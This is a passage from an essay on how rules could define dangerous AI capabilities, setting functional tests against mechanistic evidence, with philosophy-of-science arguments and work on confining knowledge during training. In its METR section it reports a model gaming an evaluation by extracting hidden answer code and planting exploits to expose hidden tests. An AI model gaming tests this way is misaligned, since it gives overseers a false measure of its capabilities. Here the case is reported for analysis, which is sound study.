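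The circuits still differed when the wording changed. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for making a verb agree with its subject fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap. The researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different patterns. If so, this is multiple realization within a single model, and better methods would not remove it. But they inferred this from differences in connections and importance scores, and Makou and colleagues showed that such differences can be misleading.

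More thorough experiments can settle some cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two internal parts, A and B. Each copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits doesn't decide between them.

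Now suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The real system outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B refutes the explanation that includes only A. Only an explanation that includes both parts fits both results. But in a large network, nobody knows in general which experiments would be enough to rule out the wrong explanations. Until somebody does, an honest auditor should report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one.

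How much work an audit takes also depends on what the auditor claims. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a researcher needs only one example to show that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but must rule out every smaller circuit to show that none of them is. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, which make about 528 million possible pairs alone. Auditors can therefore apply a rule that restricts models containing a sufficient mechanism much more easily than a rule that clears models lacking one.

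Requiring auditors to use the same method could also lead them all to agree on the wrong answer. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace the signals on all other connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that this score can be higher for the worse of two equally large circuits. The replacements feed unusual inputs to the remaining parts, and a circuit may score well because it still works on those inputs, even if it matches the intact model less closely.

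### Behavioural scores also depend on choices

It would be unfair to hold mechanistic evidence to a standard that behavioural tests do not meet. In June 2026, the research group METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR expresses results as a time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model itself runs.

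The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it included exploits in its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
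| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

Mahale's filing test also applies here. Suppose a rule restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours (an invented threshold). GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under one treatment and above it under two, so the modal share would be 67 per cent and the claim would fail the test. If the threshold were 8 hours, all three estimates would exceed it and the modal share would be 100 per cent. A functional criterion can therefore be as unstable as a mechanistic one when a model is close to the threshold.

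Part of this disagreement is easier to resolve than a dispute about circuits. Everyone can see from the record that the model extracted the hidden code. A regulator can decide in advance whether that counts as success, based on what the rule is for. If the rule is about skill at exploiting software, the extraction might itself be evidence of the capability. A regulator cannot decide in the same way whether a behaviour comes from a model's early or late layers.

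But how well the model would have done without cheating is a factual question, and choosing a scoring rule does not settle it. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so that estimate has a wide interval. METR instead used other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It could not say which of the three time horizons was most accurate.

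## Can one category cover several mechanisms and still be useful?

A functional category such as "can write working exploits" still applies when a new mechanism appears, but it may be uninformative if it covers a mixture of mechanisms. What evaluators learn from studying one system may be false of another that works differently. Jaegwon Kim raised this objection against psychology, and it applies to capabilities almost unchanged.

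### Kim on jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, considers the generalisation "Jade is green". Suppose that collectors have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, even though each green piece of jade had looked like evidence about jade in general.

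Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if the cases seen so far give some reason to expect it to hold in the next one. Kim argued that "Jade is green" is not projectible because it is two laws joined together, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Ned Block (1996) gives a medical version of the argument in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. He imagines that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also belongs to the group of people who have arthritis or lupus. If their cases supported the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone in that group, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, even though there is no data on lupus.

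Kim objected to grouping things with "or" only when the two groups it joins differ in kind. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but emeralds from both places are the same kind of stone, so a green one from Africa is good evidence that the rest are green.

Kim thought that pain might be such a group. Suppose experiments show that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. That result depends on how human brains are wired, so it gives little reason to expect the same of Martians who feel pain through a quite different physical mechanism. Kim supported this with his Causal Inheritance Principle, which holds that a particular pain can cause only what its physical realizer can cause. If the realizers have different causal powers, so do the pains. There could then be separate theories of human pain and Martian pain, but no single theory of pain, just as there is no science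 of jade. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly holds that if mental states are multiply realized functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be separate sciences.

In AI, for example, suppose researchers find a way of removing exploitation skill that works on all ten models they try. All ten use mechanism A, but of all the models that can write exploits, 60 per cent use A and 40 per cent use B. If the method works on every A model and on a fraction q of B models, it will work on the next capable model with probability 0.6 + 0.4q. The researchers have not tested any B models, so they have no evidence about q, and the probability could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent.

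### Fodor, Block and Weiskopf reply

One of Jerry Fodor's 1997 replies to Kim, according to Gozzano's *Second Order Properties*, was that Kim had described a sampling mistake rather than a defect in the category. Gozzano illustrates this with the law that all metals expand when heated. Copper and iron are different kinds of substance, but researchers who discovered that they had tested only copper would test iron or narrow their claim, not conclude that "metal" was a useless category.

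The reply works well for the ten models. If the researchers had chosen them at random from all capable models, the chance that all ten would be A models would have been 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. A random sample would almost certainly have included some B models and shown whether the method worked on them.

Fodor also thought Kim had overlooked a difference between jade and pain. Jade has a closed list of possible forms, jadeite and nephrite, while pain has an open one, since silicon creatures could be in pain even if none exists. Block answers that this difference helps Kim, because projecting from known cases to an open list is even riskier than projecting to a closed one. Block seems to be right about AI, since researchers can sample existing models but not those that nobody has built yet.

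Fodor's deeper reply was that sciences such as economics plainly contain "reliable macro-level regularities" whose underlying mechanisms vary, though he admitted that he did not know why. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds it immensely implausible that such regularities are laws over and above the laws of physics. But he describes a weaker view, on which physics fixes all the regularities and biologists or economists can still discover and confirm them in their own terms. Evaluators need only this weaker view, because it lets them collect evidence for a generalisation about exploit-writing models without knowing how the models' circuits make it true.

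Block partly explains the regularities. The laws of nature limit the ways of building anything complicated, which he calls the Disney Principle after the films in which teacups think and talk. Selection then favours whatever does the job. Eyes that evolved separately share some general principles, since each has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. But natural selection can favour an eye made of any material as long as it works, so Block expects more variety in materials than in design. Training also selects for results, so the properties most likely to be common to all exploit-writing models are those that the task rewards. The internal details may vary, and how much they do is the question of convergence.

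The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf gives a real example in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, where he compares the eyes of horseshoe crabs and mammals. In both, a strongly stimulated light receptor dampens the signals from its neighbours. This process, called lateral inhibition, sharpens edges. Both animals see Mach bands, light or dark stripes that appear at the ends of a gradual change in brightness although nothing in the scene corresponds to them. On the standard account, lateral inhibition explains the stripes.

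The mechanisms of lateral inhibition are quite different. In the crab, nerve fibres branch almost at random between neighbouring units of a compound eye, and histamine carries the inhibiting signal. The mammalian retina has orderly layers and many more cell types, and it uses a different chemical, GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that have lateral inhibition without any chemical signals.

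Weiskopf concludes that a functional property can support real generalisations even though its realizers differ. He accepts that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, but points out that it would still be a shared process carried out by different mechanisms. He thinks functional properties are common but few of them are kinds, because a kind has to support a rich set of non-accidental regularities. Researchers can only find out case by case whether a property does this.

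The same example shows where Kim is right. Compounds that block the release of chemical signals have no effect on a silicon retina, so nobody could learn how to interfere with the chip by experimenting on the crab.

### Which generalisations carry over?

Block discusses another functional category, substances that make people sleep. It includes secobarbital and diazepam, which are chemically different and work in different ways. If every sleep-inducing substance in a laboratory turned out to cause cancer, but all of them were secobarbital, we couldn't infer that diazepam causes cancer too. But the warning "don't drive after taking this" applies to both drugs, because sleepiness makes driving dangerous however the drug causes it.

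Generalisations about exploitation skill divide in a similar way.

| Generalisation | Does it hold for a system with a different mechanism? |
|---|---|
| A system that can break into a hospital's server can expose patients' records | Yes, because the harm follows from the break-in |
| Repairing a flaw stops attacks that depend on it | Yes, because the repair changes the target |
| Restricting access to a system reduces misuse | Yes, because the restriction applies to users |
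| A system that passes this test can attack unfamiliar targets | Not reliably, because skills with the same test score may extend differently |
| The skill will grow as developers train larger models | Perhaps on average, but not for every system |
| Disabling a certain component removes the skill | Only if the other system depends on a corresponding component |
| A probe that detects the skill in one system will detect it in another | Only if both represent it in a similar way |

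The first three are projectible, and they are the ones a regulator most needs when deciding whether to restrict a system. But a safeguard inside the model, such as training it to refuse requests for exploits, changes the model's internal computation, and success with one model does not guarantee success with another.

Evaluators can fit a trend in capability growth to the scores of many models without knowing how any of them works. Such a trend is the kind of regularity Fodor had in mind, but it may fail for a particular model. If one model relies on remembered faults and another on long written reasoning, giving both more computation per attempt might help the second much more than the first.

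Even the description "this model has lost the capability" can hide an important difference in how durable the loss is. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from small language models by several methods, then retrained the models on a mixture that included biology texts to see how quickly it came back. One method, RMU, makes a finished model forget by further training. Another confined biology to one part of the network during the original training, so that the researchers could delete it. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model, while the other needed 92 million, about seven times as many.

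Functional categories may still be useful despite Kim's objection, but people who use one should check whether each generalisation depends on the result or on the mechanism that produces it. Generalisations that depend on the mechanism need a narrower category.

### A criterion for one family

Kim had a constructive proposal for such cases. He rejected a single physical definition of pain but thought that scientists could find one for each type of creature, which he called a local reduction. It has the form

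S → (M ↔ P)

Something of structure type S has the mental state M if and only if it has the physical property P, and P can differ from one type to another. Similarly, a local criterion for a dangerous capability C would be that a model in family S has C if and only if it contains mechanism P.

Some philosophers require only that a physical state P be sufficient for a mental state M. Kim thought this was a mistake because anyone designing a system with a psychology needs to control both when a mental state occurs and when it doesn't, which requires a condition that is both necessary and sufficient within that system. A developer who wants to both detect and remove a capability also needs such a condition.

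The difficulty is deciding how narrow the family must be. Critics pointed out that people's brains differ, and that one person's brain changes with age or injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to a whole species because they have good grounds for expecting them. If individuals differed enormously, each would still fall under some structure type, but the types might be too narrow to be worth studying. Block describes how the categories could shrink from human pain to "Ned-pain" and finally "Ned-pain-now".

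The AI equivalent of Ned-pain-now is one saved version of one model running in one harness. A criterion that narrow can be perfectly accurate and still give no information about the next release. How wide a family of models one criterion can cover is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is limited to simple tasks. GPT-2 models of two sizes seem to use one mechanism to complete sentences with the right name, and Pythia models seem to use another. Even within one family, a probe may need to be realigned before it works on a separately trained copy.

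Local criteria would be most useful for large numbers of close relatives. Suppose outsiders publish 500 modified copies of an open model. Running a full cyber range on each would take a lot of work, while checking each for mechanism P might take little. If 100 copies contain P, evaluators could test those first, then test 59 of the other 400 chosen at random. If none of the 59 could write exploits, the evaluators could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the copies without P, or fewer than 20 copies, had the skill. Whether that remaining risk is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with one such copy.

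Auditors would need to revalidate a local criterion whenever something might have created another route to the capability. Further training could do this, as could a new harness with a program-analysis tool that takes over work P used to do. Auditors would also need to revalidate the criterion if the exploitation test changes, because C is a capability under stated conditions, and different conditions may require a different mechanism. Revalidation is most urgent once any model in the family passes the test without P.

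Each recheck has to cover both directions of the "if and only if". Auditors should test some models that lack P, to look for capable ones, and some that contain P, to look for harmless ones. They should also disable P in a capable model and see whether the skill survives. All of these checks require the functional test, so a local criterion can reduce the number of functional tests but cannot replace them.

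### Two ways to ban a drug

Legislators writing drug laws have also had to choose between classifying drugs by their chemical structure and by their effects. The analogy is limited, since nobody can make a molecule more dangerous by giving it tools or further training.

In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A substance belongs to the class if its molecule differs from fentanyl's in one or more of several listed ways. The ban therefore covers drugs that nobody has made yet, which a list of named drugs could not do. It also covers molecules that fit the definition but turn out to be inactive. It does not cover the nitazenes, a group of powerful opioids with a different chemical structure, which the agency has had to ban separately.

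The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effects. They must alter a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine and caffeine do this too, so the Act has to exempt them. The definition also led to a dispute about poppers, which people inhale for a brief rush. The government's advisers thought that poppers affected the brain only indirectly and so fell outside the definition. The dispute arose from the phrase about the nervous system, the only part of the definition that concerns how a drug works.

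The UK kept its older controls on named drugs and chemical families. The 2016 Act exempts drugs those controls already cover and applies to other substances because of their effects. Rules for AI could also combine the two types of criterion, but function would have to take precedence where they conflict.

### Letting a mechanism add but not remove

Under a layered rule, function would determine which systems belong in the category. Mechanistic evidence could provisionally add a system, but could remove one only if auditors had ruled out every other mechanism that might plausibly produce the capability.

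| Functional test | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Any | In the category |
| Failed | Auditors find a mechanism known to produce the capability | Provisionally in, until a better test |
| Failed | Auditors find no such mechanism | Out, because of the test result |
| Not yet done | Auditors find no such mechanism | Undecided, so test it |

The rule treats positive and negative findings differently. Finding a mechanism that few harmless models contain is strong evidence that a model has the skill. If a capable model might use a different mechanism, though, failing to find this one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

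If auditors wrongly add a model to the category, its developer has to wait for another test, whereas wrongly removing one leaves a system that can break into computers without safeguards. Disagreement between auditors is easier to tolerate as a result, since a mistaken report of such a mechanism would lead to a retest rather than a permanent restriction.

Mechanistic evidence can show that a test failed to measure a capability, for example because the model found the answers in a hidden file. The model may still have the capability, so this evidence alone is not a reason to remove the model from the category. The evaluators should close the loophole and run the test again.

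A more serious objection is that developers would have little reason to look inside their own models. If findings can only count against a model, the safest choice for its developer is not to look for them. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to examine the most capable models, or by rewarding them for doing so. For example, regulators might let a developer who had documented how a model's skill worked run fewer tests after a minor update, as long as the local criterion was still valid.

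The exception in the rule is hard to satisfy for an ordinary network, because nobody knows in advance where training will put a skill or how many mechanisms will produce it. Developers might do better to decide where the skill should go before training begins.

### Building the mechanism in

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way to do this. During training, a network repeatedly processes text, and a calculation shows how each weight should change to improve the next prediction. Together, these suggested changes are called the gradient. Gradient routing controls which parts of the network a given text can change, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a chosen place.

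One experiment used 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to direct learning into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers then removed those neurons and retrained the model on virology. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was still 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was about 20 per cent higher on the weapons-related text and 3 per cent higher on the educational text. The change was well targeted, but a 20 per cent rise in perplexity is far from enough to show that the model could no longer help anyone make a weapon.

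Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the subject they want to remove. For the Wikipedia experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training then treats texts in three ways:

- When a text carries the label "biology", it can change only the reserved weights.
- When a text carries a label showing that it is about something else, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model reads it, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
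- Texts without a label change the whole network as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The third group matters because labels are never complete. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. This is probably because once the reserved part handles Spanish, new Spanish text mostly changes that part even without a label. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

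The Wikipedia experiment used a model with 254 million weights and compared the method with filtering, in which developers leave texts on the subject out of the training data. At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with the method was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and also worse than one trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

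This model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, matching the figure for the stricter filter. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7-billion-token training set, or about 137 million tokens. Relearning therefore took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the original set contained, which is much closer to learning the subject afresh than to uncovering hidden knowledge.

If such methods worked on frontier models, a local criterion would be much easier to apply. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run would yield two versions of a model, one with the reserved part for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Auditors with access to the weights could check whether the reserved weights were zero.

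They could not rely on that check for long. Anyone who can retrain the public version can teach it biology again, and the new knowledge might be stored anywhere in the network. The model could then regain the capability while the reserved weights were still zero. Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, and regard the method as one layer of protection among several.

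Their models are also far smaller than frontier systems and don't use mixture-of-experts, a design common in modern models in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

Exploitation skill would probably be harder to confine than biology or Spanish, because much of it consists of abilities that programmers use every day, such as reading code, finding mistakes and working out why a program crashed. If a developer put all of these in the reserved part, deleting it would remove most of the model's value as a programming assistant. If the developer reserved only published exploits and descriptions of attacks, the remaining model could still read code, use a scanner and try again after each failure. Evaluators would have to test that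 model with a good harness to find out what it could do.
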